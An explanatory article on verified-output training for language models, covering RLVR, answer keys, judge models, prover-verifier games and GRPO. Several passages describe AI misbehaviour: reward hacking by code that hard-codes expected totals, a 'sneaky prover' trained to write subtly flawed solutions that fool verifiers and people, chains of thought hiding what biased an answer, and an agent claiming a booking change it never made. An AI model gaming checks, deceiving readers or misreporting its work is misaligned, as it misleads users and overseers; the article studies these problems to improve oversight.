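# Verified-output training as a possible standard for accurate and trustworthy language models

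## What verified-output training is, and what it would mean for it to be standard

Verified-output training rewards a language model based on a separate check of its output. The check can be as simple as comparing a number with a stored answer, or as strict as a program that inspects every line of a mathematical proof. Developers have used this training mostly for mathematics, programming and science. It is an open question whether it could become the standard way to make models accurate in the work people buy them for, such as bookkeeping or drafting medical notes. The answer depends largely on what each check can detect.

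### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which developers call pretraining. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), all laboratories followed this with two shorter stages at the start of 2025. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, trained on people's preferences, typically scores the outputs. During 2025 laboratories added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores the outputs instead.

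Lambert's textbook on these later stages, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure as a simple cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model towards the correct answers, and repeat with the same questions. Suppose a model attempts an invoice total eight times and gets it right three times. The check gives those three attempts a reward of 1 and the other five a 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text like the three correct attempts becomes slightly more probable. Nobody has to show the model how to do the sum. Imitation training usually goes through its examples once or twice, while RLVR can go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert writes that this repetition makes a behaviour that worked only now and then reliable.

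*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective in a form equivalent to this:

maximise E[verify(y, y\*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's output, y\* is the stored answer, and "verify" returns the result of the check, so the first term is the average share of outputs that pass. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities (π) move away from those of a reference copy (π_ref), and β sets the penalty's weight. Only "verify" connects the formula to truth, so if the check accepts a false output, training makes the model more likely to produce it.

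Researchers take the terms "prover" and "verifier" from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful party makes a claim and a weaker one questions it before deciding whether to accept it. In verified-output training, the prover is the model that produces an answer and the reasoning offered to support it. The verifier decides whether to accept the answer, and can be a program, another model or a person. Ground truth is the answer known to be right. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Many products hide this text from the user.

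A verifier can fail by rejecting right answers or by accepting wrong ones. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a property to rule out each failure. Completeness holds when the prover produces right solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness holds when the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to deceive it. Both properties matter, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. No real model fully meets either definition, so in practice people measure a false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. That rate depends on where the wrong outputs come from. A verifier that rarely accepts honest mistakes may do much worse against errors that a model has learned to disguise.

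### Four checks on one invoice

An office orders 12 chairs at £45 each and 3 desks at £180 each. The supplier takes 10% off any order above £1,000, and 20% sales tax applies to the discounted price. The goods come to £1,080, the discount brings that to £972, the tax adds £194.40, and the office owes £1,166.40.

With an answer key, someone stores "1,166.40" in advance, and a program compares it with the model's final figure. A match confirms only the final figure, so an answer can pass even if its working is wrong. If the model adds the tax before taking the discount, it still reaches £1,166.40, because the order of the two multiplications makes no difference, but its working shows £216 of tax instead of the correct £194.40. The key may also be wrong, and outside mathematics it often is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written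 medical notes from two collections that researchers use as reference answers, comparing each note with the transcript of its consultation. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note.

If the model is instead asked to write code that totals any invoice from this supplier, a test program can check the code by running it on a few orders with known totals. Lambert points out that such a check needs no single right answer, since many different programs can pass. He and his co-authors had first meant to name the method after ground truth, but for this reason they named it after verifiable rewards. Passing shows only that the code works on the orders tried. If none of them is for exactly £1,000, the tests could miss a program that wrongly applies the discount at that amount. Code that merely stored the expected totals and printed them would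 also pass. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure.

A second model can read the working. It might notice the £216, and it can judge things that no program can score, such as whether a covering letter explains the discount clearly. Developers often give it a weighted list of criteria to mark as met or unmet, and the resulting score is called a rubric reward. The model's approval is weaker evidence than a program's, because it shows only that this model found no fault on this reading. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, contrasts a program, which returns the same score every time using almost no compute, with a learned scorer, which is an approximation with flaws that the model in training can find. Even when nobody was trying to fool them, the judging models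 that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note in 93.2% of repeat runs, a high rate but below the 100% a program would have achieved. The book recommends making tasks checkable by program wherever possible and keeping learned scoring for open-ended work.

A formal proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, gives the strongest certificate. Someone writes the supplier's pricing rule as a precise logical statement, and the model must supply its code with a proof that the code follows the rule for every possible order. The checker then tests each step of the proof against fixed rules of inference. If it accepts the proof, the code is correct under that statement for the order of exactly £1,000 and for orders nobody thought of. However, the person writing the statement may have mistranslated the supplier's contract. If they put the threshold at £100, the checker will accept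 a valid proof about the wrong discount. The proof also cannot detect errors in the order itself, such as a clerk typing 21 chairs instead of 12.

### When checking is easier than doing

Verified-output training is worthwhile only if checking an answer takes less work than producing it, which is often the case. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives sudoku as an example, and the mathematician Bonato (2018) explains that a filled grid can be checked by scanning each row, column and three-by-three box for the digits 1 to 9. That takes 27 short scans, however long the puzzle took to solve. The checker needs only the grid and the rules, which fully define a correct solution.

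Other tasks lack this advantage. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as long to check as to work out. Checking the invoice from scratch also means redoing the sum, and the answer key makes the check instant only because somebody did the sum beforehand. Wei treats such preparation as a way of improving the asymmetry. That is true for training, where one stored total can score thousands of attempts at the same invoice, but a new invoice has no stored total to check against.

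Some tasks are hard to check even with preparation. One example is checking whether a clinical note, drafted by software that listens to a medical consultation, leaves out anything important. A checker can detect an invented symptom by looking for it in the transcript, but ruling out omissions requires going through the whole consultation and deciding what should have been recorded, which is a large part of writing the note.

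Fox and colleagues measured the difference by building 500 pairs of notes, in which one note was clean and the other had a single flaw, and asking judging models to score both. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs (counting ties as half) when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% (50% is chance) when it was an omission. Making the judge first list the transcript's facts and look for each one in the note helped somewhat. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. The lead author works at Composo, a company that uses a judge of this kind in its own production evaluation. The eight designs ran at low-compute settings that left the model no room to reason. A judge from a second model family, which could not run without reasoning, caught around a fifth of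 omissions with few false alarms. The size of the gap will probably change with better models and more compute, but the gap appeared in both families. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had earlier found that models of that time did poorly at naming deleted passages, even with the original text beside the cut one.

It is also hard to decide which details are "important". When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade how much each detail mattered, the models agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). In a separate comparison, two graders using a written rubric reached 0.66. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the question meant, and someone has to settle that before any check can run. Human reviewers are not a dependable fallback either. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted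 messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, which included omissions.

### Three meanings of "standard"

People who call verified-output training "standard", or want it to be, can mean different things. One meaning is that laboratories commonly use it, which is close to settled for mathematics and code. Karpathy calls RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, and Lambert describes the entire industry as having adopted it.

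Verified-output training could also become a standard for product claims. A company that advertised an accurate medical scribe would then have to expect questions about what checked the notes, on which cases, and how many wrong notes got through. Buyers have reason to ask, since misplaced trust in vendors' assurances is one of the recurring ways health software has gone wrong, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

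In the strictest sense, "standard" means a formal requirement in a technical standard, purchasing contract or law, which a supplier would breach by skipping the check. The wording of a requirement must be precise enough for an outsider to test whether it has been met. "Trained with verifiable rewards" is far too vague, because it covers training with a careless answer key as well as training with a sound proof checker.

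Evidence that one meaning applies does not show that the next one does. A laboratory can train a model on a million checked mathematics problems and sell it as a medical scribe even though nobody has scored its notes. A hospital can require a check on every note, however the developer trained the model.

### Accuracy and trustworthiness

Accuracy is how often a model's outputs are right. Trustworthiness, as used here, is whether a user can tell when to rely on an output. Suppose one bookkeeping assistant gets 95 of 100 invoices right and presents them all with equal confidence. Another gets only 90 right but marks 12 as doubtful, including the 10 it got wrong. An office using the second assistant can recheck those 12 invoices and end up with 100 correct totals. With the more accurate assistant, it would have to recheck all 100 or accept five errors it can't locate.

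Calibration and legibility help a user tell whether an answer is right. Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Legibility is how easily a person can see from the text whether a solution is right. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee either one. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, training a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems raised its accuracy but made its solutions harder to judge. OpenAI's summary of that work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people checking those solutions under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained models. This is one result on one set of school problems, but it shows that a model's score on an answer key can rise while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch.

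### How the checking should be used

Kirchner and colleagues want to train strong models to write answers that a weaker checker can verify, expecting that people will then be able to check them too. Wei thinks AI will eventually solve any solvable task that is easy to verify, which would extend rewards for checked results well beyond mathematics and code, where they are already normal. A third view is that answers should be checked when the model is used, as in the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these as having a fixed verifier question the model about each answer. Sceptics reply that most of the work people want done has no check as good as an answer key, and that a model trained hard against a poor check learns to pass the check rather than to do the work well.

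## The case for training answers that a weaker checker can verify

When a model does a task better than people can, they can't check its answers by redoing the work. Kirchner and colleagues think people could still do the easier job of following the model's argument and finding its errors, provided the model wrote it to be followed. They compare this to courts, which have to explain their decisions in written opinions that others can criticize. They propose training models directly to write arguments that can be checked this way, with a small language model standing in for the human reader.

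A small model is easier to use at scale than a panel of human raters, and researchers can make it weaker or stronger to see how much the gap in ability between writer and reader matters. Nobody has to write examples of clear reasoning or rate drafts for clarity, which OpenAI considers a significant advantage for aligning future systems that outperform people. The approach assumes that if a weak model can check a text, a hurried person can too.

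Training answers that a weaker checker can verify also avoids relying on a model's account of its own reasoning, which may be untrue. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which chains of thought left out factors that had biased the answer. Kirchner and colleagues don't need the account to be true, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

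### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, are given a yes-or-no question. The prover, which is more powerful, sends the verifier a message, and the verifier then answers. The verifier earns reward for the right answer, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. Their rewards align when the right answer is yes and conflict when it is no, so the verifier gains only from messages it can confirm for itself.

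In this setting, a verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it to accept a correct yes answer, and sound if no prover can convince it to accept an incorrect one. Soundness is much harder to establish because it has to hold against every possible argument, including those nobody has tried, while completeness requires only that good arguments exist.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

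Whether either network learns to check answers in this game depends on which one fixes its strategy first. That network is called the leader. The other network, the follower, responds as well as it can, and the leader chooses its strategy with that response in mind. A pair of strategies that neither network would change under these rules is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Anil and colleagues show that the game fails if the prover leads. Suppose half of all questions have the answer yes, and the prover's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If the prover commits to messages that carry no information, the verifier's best answer is p = 0.5, and the prover's loss is always 0.69. If the messages carry some information, the verifier adapts to it, and might give yes a probability of 90% when yes is right and 10% when it is wrong. The prover's average loss is then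 (0.11 + 2.30) / 2, or about 1.20. The prover's loss is lower when it sends noise, so it learns to send noise. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much falsehood that people can no longer tell what is true.

If the verifier leads, it commits to a way of checking claims, and the prover then looks for flaws in it. Flaws reduce the verifier's reward, so its best choice is a rule that all true claims and no false ones can pass. The prover can then convince the verifier only with a real proof. The verifier must also commit before it sees the question. Otherwise "always answer yes" would be a perfect strategy for any question whose answer is yes, and the verifier would not learn to check anything. Anil and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, reaching an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol.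 If both networks commit at the same time, a good protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither network can start a useful exchange alone.

They tried the game on two toy problems. In one, a 10-by-10 picture of red and blue squares contains a single plus sign, and the verifier has to name its colour although it can process only part of the picture. The prover suggests where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus when its colour matched the answer the prover was arguing for. Otherwise, it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and rejected the prover's answer.

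High accuracy during training proves little in such a game, because the verifier may have learned a "tell", an accidental feature of the prover's messages that goes with one answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and in a second test they optimised the messages directly. The frozen verifier scored at least 0.99 for resisting false claims in every test, while one trained alongside a purely cooperative prover scored zero.

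Anil and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. False proofs that the verifier would accept may exist but be hard to find. The theorems describe exact equilibria, while real training only approximates one, and they warn that deploying a system before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour. They also did not solve for the verifier-first equilibrium directly, because the computation is often too demanding. Instead, they alternated updates to the two networks and used the frozen-verifier tests to check the result.

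### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models and school mathematics. Their prover chooses its own answer to a word problem and writes a solution, which the verifier scores. Since there is no longer a fixed "yes" to argue for, one model plays two prover roles, assigned by the prompt. It earns reward for convincing solutions that are correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt sets a "dishonest mode" and asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.

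Write π for the helpful prover, v for the verifier and H for the family of models to which the prover belongs. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right final answer to problem x, and 0 if not. The two properties are then:

- Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

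Soundness here covers only provers from the same family as the helpful one, which excludes stronger models. Kirchner and colleagues chose this definition because they want to know whether one system can rely on another of a given size, design and training. The verifier therefore has to withstand only the kind of model that people will actually use.

Their definition of completeness also requires the prover to get every problem right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call this unnatural, since a model could fail some problems and still give checkable proofs on the rest. Kim and Lee's definition requires only that the verifier accept the correct solutions the prover produces. This seems better for users, who need to tell good answers from bad ones even when the model is far from perfect.

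In Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues show that a verifier-first equilibrium of the game is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness if the prover's reward meets two conditions: a solution that fits the assigned role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing one earns more.

If the verifier never errs, it has nothing to improve, the helpful prover already earns the maximum, and the sneaky prover can't gain by switching solutions because every wrong solution scores zero. To prove the converse, suppose the players are at an equilibrium and some wrong solution would fool the verifier. The sneaky prover would earn more by switching to that solution, which contradicts the equilibrium. Likewise, the helpful prover can't get a problem wrong at equilibrium, because it would earn more by switching to a right solution.

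The theorem assumes that the provers can produce any solution to any problem, and its proof relies on the existence of a verifier that makes no mistakes. Kim and Lee, who prove a closely related theorem, state explicitly that a perfect classifier exists and that the verifier can therefore reach the best possible score. But the theorem doesn't answer the practical question of whether a small model can become such a classifier. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't match the assumptions exactly and that they have no guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

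### One round of training

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover's pretraining used roughly a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. Kirchner and colleagues took a public collection of grade-school word problems, added 100,000 synthetic ones generated with ChatGPT, and split the combined set in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem.

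Each round begins by training the verifier on solutions from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of the solutions are right and half are wrong, so the verifier can't do well by approving nearly everything. The training compares a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and trains the verifier to score the right one higher.

The prover then trains by writing a batch of solutions to a problem in a randomly chosen role, either helpful or sneaky. The verifier scores the solutions, an automatic grader checks each final answer against the key, and the reward depends on both results. In the main experiment, the round stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The verifier's training data for the next round included those wrong solutions, so the same trick would no longer work. Both models returned to their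 original weights at the start of each round, and only the mixture of solutions changed.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how this changes the sneaky prover. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The sneaky solution from round 1 correctly finds that Shawna is 9, but then gives five times nine as 36. In round 3, the multiplication is correct, but the solution makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gives 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. A reader can catch this error only by going back to the wording of the problem.

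### Paying more for a convincing mistake than for an unconvincing truth

Kirchner and colleagues tried several rewards and preferred one they call signed relative convincingness. It subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score, so a positive result means the solution was more convincing than average. A helpful solution with a positive result receives a reward of that amount if it is right and the negative of that amount if it is wrong. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, right or wrong.

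The table applies this rule to four helpful solutions to one problem. The last column shows a rival reward, correctness-gated convincingness, which pays the verifier's score for a right solution and a flat −2 for a wrong one. (The rival uses scores without centring, and for simplicity the table treats the two kinds of score as the same.)

| Helpful solution | Verifier's score | Preferred reward | Rival reward |
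|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Right | −0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | −0.9 | −1 | −2 |

Under the preferred reward, the unconvincing right solution in the third row earns less than the convincing wrong one in the second. This happens whenever the wrong solution's centred score is between 0 and 1. It violates the first condition of Theorem 1, which requires that a right solution from the helpful prover always earn more than a wrong one. The rival reward satisfies that condition.

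Kirchner and colleagues made this departure because the rival reward trained badly. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but only slowly learned to be convincing. They suspect that the two roles settled into different writing styles, so the verifier could score well by recognising the style without looking for errors, which is the "tell" that worried Anil and colleagues. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the preferred reward, its guesses were nearly perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. With the rival reward, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart. They add that they may not have tuned the rival reward as well as they could have.

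So the theorem doesn't cover the reward that worked, and the case for that reward is empirical. The reward may also steer the prover away from methods that work, because a correct solution that the small model can't follow gets the same −1 as nonsense.

### What the readers could catch

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover without a verifier, rewarding it only when its final answer matched the key. Its solutions grew longer, worked the same problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training, even though the answers were still right. Hurried evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where catching mistakes matters most.

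Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason why this can happen. A reward for the final answer doesn't constrain the text before it, and they prove that under such training a model's writing can drift any distance from human language without losing reward. Imitation training limits this drift because the model learns from a fixed set of examples. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward the model can reach. They don't establish by how much, and they think some tasks may need very little drift for an acceptable score. In their experiments, drift appeared when a model had to learn a kind of reasoning that the base model couldn't already produce.

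Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. According to OpenAI, its accuracy improved about half as much as that of a prover trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee report final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

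The verifier improved too. New sneaky provers, trained to attack it, needed more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Two of the three kinds of attack still worked against the standard-sized verifier until round 4, though larger verifiers were harder to fool.

In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether the whole solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each worked for at most four hours and got no feedback on whether their judgements were correct. Kirchner and colleagues dropped four contractors whose results were no better than guessing, and collected 15,983 judgements. They showed each person a balance of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, in shuffled order.

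This design is better suited to comparing training methods than to predicting results in ordinary use. For about a third of the problems in each round, the 128 attempted solutions were all right or all wrong, and the study left those problems out. People therefore saw problems of medium difficulty, with about half the solutions wrong. Someone checking a model that is usually right sees fewer errors and may read less carefully, but might also have more than 45 seconds.

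The evidence about deliberate deception is much weaker. In the main study, people saw only solutions from provers trained to give correct answers. The sneaky solutions appeared in an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The pilot showed solutions in order of training round over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results, as Kirchner and colleagues admit. People in the pilot became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the models' training went on, and the paper's abstract reports that decline without that caveat. The same pilot also produced the findings that solutions were hard for people to judge when the verifier was as large as the prover, and that a version of the training with no roles, in which the prover maximised the verifier's score, did not significantly improve human judgement.

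Kirchner and colleagues see the decline as partly good news because it suggests that what fools a small model also fools people, which would make the small model a fair stand-in for human readers. But it also means that training made the solution-writing model better at deceiving people. Unlike the verifier, the human readers had not learned from each round's tricks. Users benefit from the training when the model writes in its helpful role, but the same model can also write sneaky solutions, and the study gives little reason to think that a person could tell the two apart.

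Earlier experiments give some reason for caution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews studies in which a judge hears from a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. These judges were less accurate than judges who heard two advisers argue for opposite answers. When the advisers were human, many errors came from the adviser obscuring relevant evidence. Kirchner and colleagues note that their set-up resembles the single-adviser arrangement.

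### What others have been able to repeat

No published work seems to have repeated the human study, so the most important finding, that training against a small model helps people, remains unconfirmed outside OpenAI. The closest thing to a replication is an appendix by Kim and Lee. They used much smaller open models, a Llama 2 prover with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen2 verifier with 1.5 billion, on a similar collection of school problems. Training only for right answers raised the prover's accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, while their version of the prover-verifier method raised it to only 22.3%.

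That is about a quarter of the available gain, compared with half at OpenAI. The direction of the result held up, but how much accuracy is lost probably depends heavily on the details of training. Kim and Lee showed the sneaky prover the right answer, rescaled the verifier's scores, and used a different training algorithm and different prompts. They also stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They suggest that some of the loss may have come from making the prover write its proof without thinking first. They ran no tests with people.

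Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether more accurate models write reasoning that weaker models can use. They collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models, gave partial texts to much weaker models, and measured how often the weaker models finished the problem correctly. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so the pattern is loose. The test did not include attempts to deceive the reader, and it measured whether a weaker model could continue an argument, which is a different skill from finding an error in one.

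*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four user studies, in each of which people rated a different kind of reasoning text. Readers found summaries and after-the-fact explanations of the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model trained with verifiable rewards, easier to understand than the raw text. This fits the view that reasoning trained for right answers is hard for people to read. But the studies recorded how understandable the text seemed, and a wrong solution can seem understandable too. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the theory by generalising the game of Anil and colleagues, but theory can't settle whether people catch more errors.

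### The answer key is still there

The method needs known answers at every stage. The verifier learns from solutions that a grader has marked right or wrong, and both of the prover's roles depend on the same marks. This is a problem for a proposal aimed at work that people can't judge, because nobody will have an answer key for much of it. Kirchner and colleagues say their set-up is less relevant where known answers are too hard or too expensive to collect.

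The answer key can also mislead the verifier, because it confirms only the final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on grade-school math problems for which a program could check the reasoning as well as the answer. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid reasoning. A verifier trained on answer-key marks would learn to approve those solutions, whereas the contractors at OpenAI had to judge the whole argument. The mismatch probably did little damage on easy problems, but it would matter more on the hard ones, where people most want help.

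Kirchner and colleagues list further limits. They used only one set of problems, which they describe as relatively easy, with fairly standard solutions. The method suits only tasks where people can put their reasons into words, which excludes tasks like recognising a particular face. They think the accuracy loss may be larger than necessary because the same text had to solve the problem and justify the answer, and a second model could write the justification instead. They also had no principled way to stop training the baseline early, when its solutions would have been less accurate but easier to read, so the comparison may favour their method.

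They hope that a model which has learned to write checkable solutions in one subject will also do so in subjects with no answer key. They expect that training on a diverse set of subjects could produce this, but trained on only one and did not test any others.

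## The case that rewards for checked results are already normal and will spread

Researchers have tried prover-verifier training on language models mainly with school mathematics, but companies already use ordinary RLVR, in which nobody trains a prover to deceive the checker, in training the models they sell. Some researchers therefore think the question of a standard is partly settled, because laboratories know how to train on checked results and the remaining work is to build checks for more kinds of task.

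### Why supporters expect it to spread

Wei predicts that AI will solve whatever is easy to check. He bases this on his "verifier's law", which holds that a task becomes easier to train for as its results become easier to check. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026) summarises his five conditions for an easy check: answers are objectively right or wrong, one check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the results closely track real quality, and answers can be ranked as well as passed or failed. An invoice total with a stored answer meets the first four conditions, but a clinical note fails the first if two graders disagree about which details matter.

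Karpathy similarly argues, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that a model can become very good at a task it can practice, meaning that it can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts, and be rewarded for them. Writing a program that totals invoices meets these requirements. Negotiating with a real supplier doesn't, because the supplier remembers the last attempt. A developer would first have to build a simulated supplier.

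Wei expects progress to have a "jagged edge", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to check. He also points out that solving one problem can be valuable even if nothing carries over to the next. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, can therefore focus entirely on a single unsolved problem. That works for research but helps less in bookkeeping, where every invoice is a new problem.

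Yann Dubois, who co-leads OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team, said in a 2026 podcast interview that OpenAI optimised early reasoning models such as o1-preview and o3 mainly on problems with known answers, then applied the same algorithms to messier work. He sees nothing special about code or mathematics that would stop the approach from working in law, medicine or finance (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*).

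Dubois gives two reasons why those fields have moved more slowly. People who build models also write code, so they notice coding failures that they would miss in a legal memo. Claims are also easier to check in some fields. When a model claims to have found a security flaw, for example, someone can test the claim immediately. On this account, a shortage of expert attention and data limits progress, and a laboratory can ease that shortage in the fields it chooses to work on first.

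Dubois also says that as models overtake most people in a field, fewer people can judge their work. Fields without an automatic check need those people most, because someone has to say what a good answer looks like before a model can learn to grade one. He proposes having models judge other models, which he considers one of the most important things to develop.

Better checks for finished work would also help with training. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which models have confirmed, for example, that the factual claims are accurate. He sees this as extending what mathematicians already do with Lean and programmers with test suites. His prediction is about readers deciding what to trust, but Dubois says developers could use most evaluation methods almost unchanged as training rewards.

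### How eight attempts become one training step

According to Dubois, developers of open models have largely converged on an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The chip maker NVIDIA recommends it as a default for tasks with an automatic check. GRPO treats the model's answers to one question as a group and compares their rewards. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the formula that turns those rewards into a training signal:

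A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the text of answer i more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if A_i is negative.

When three of eight attempts at an invoice pass, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing attempt scores +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. The same calculation gives different results for other groups of eight:

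| Attempts that pass | Score of each pass | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly discourages rare failures within a group of attempts. Older methods trained a separate model to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which makes it simpler to run.

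The score applies to every word of an answer. If an attempt reaches the right invoice total but wrongly states the tax as £216, training reinforces that error too. Dubois describes the same difficulty in long tasks, where a model may take many actions before anyone knows whether the result is right, and the final reward doesn't show which actions helped.

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bansal and colleagues calculate that this happens 43% of the time when the model has a 10% chance of getting a question right. More attempts per question make this less likely but take more computing power. A new field therefore needs both a way to check answers and a model that occasionally gets them right before training starts.

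### Where companies use it now

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, introduced GRPO in early 2024 in work on mathematics. Later that year, Lambert and his co-authors named RLVR in their report on Tülu 3, an openly published family of models. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, and NVIDIA credits it with showing how GRPO and verifiable rewards could improve models at mathematics, coding and reasoning.

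OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, states that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before answering. That statement doesn't specify the rewards. Dubois is more specific about o1-preview and o3, but he declines to discuss which algorithms OpenAI uses now.

NVIDIA reports that it trained Nemotron 3 Super, one of its open models, with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, and that the model made about 1.2 million attempts at tasks during this training. A company can therefore train one model on many checks at once. But the 21 verifiers aren't necessarily all reliable tests of truth, because NVIDIA uses "verifier" for anything that scores an output, including test suites, simulators, judging models and human preference labels.

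NVIDIA advises developers to start with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and to add partial credit only for real progress. Before training, they should run the reward on 50 to 100 of the model's outputs and read the scores themselves. If they disagree with the scores, they should change the reward. This takes one person perhaps a day and would catch a badly broken check. It would probably miss a fault that appears in one output in a thousand, which training could still reinforce.

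Firms can also buy services for training models on their own checks, without running a laboratory. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes guidance on using its SageMaker AI service to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. The customer designs the reward, and the examples include resolving support tickets and moderating content. AWS warns that an agent with more ways to act also has more ways to earn the reward without doing the task. The availability of such services does not show how many firms use them or whether their products became more accurate.

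### Rewarding the records an agent leaves behind

Much office work ends in a changed record, and a program can inspect that record even when it can't judge a conversation. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a case in which a model plays a travel agent and a customer asks it to note a preference for a quiet room. The model looks up the booking and tells the customer it has added the request. Someone grading only the conversation might pass the model, but the field for special requests is still empty.

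ThinkingBox is a set of simulated businesses built to catch this. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe 507 test tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consultancy's IT and personnel support. In each task the agent can read company policy, use software tools, and ask questions of a simulated customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's databases with the state they ought to be in. The reward is:

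V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

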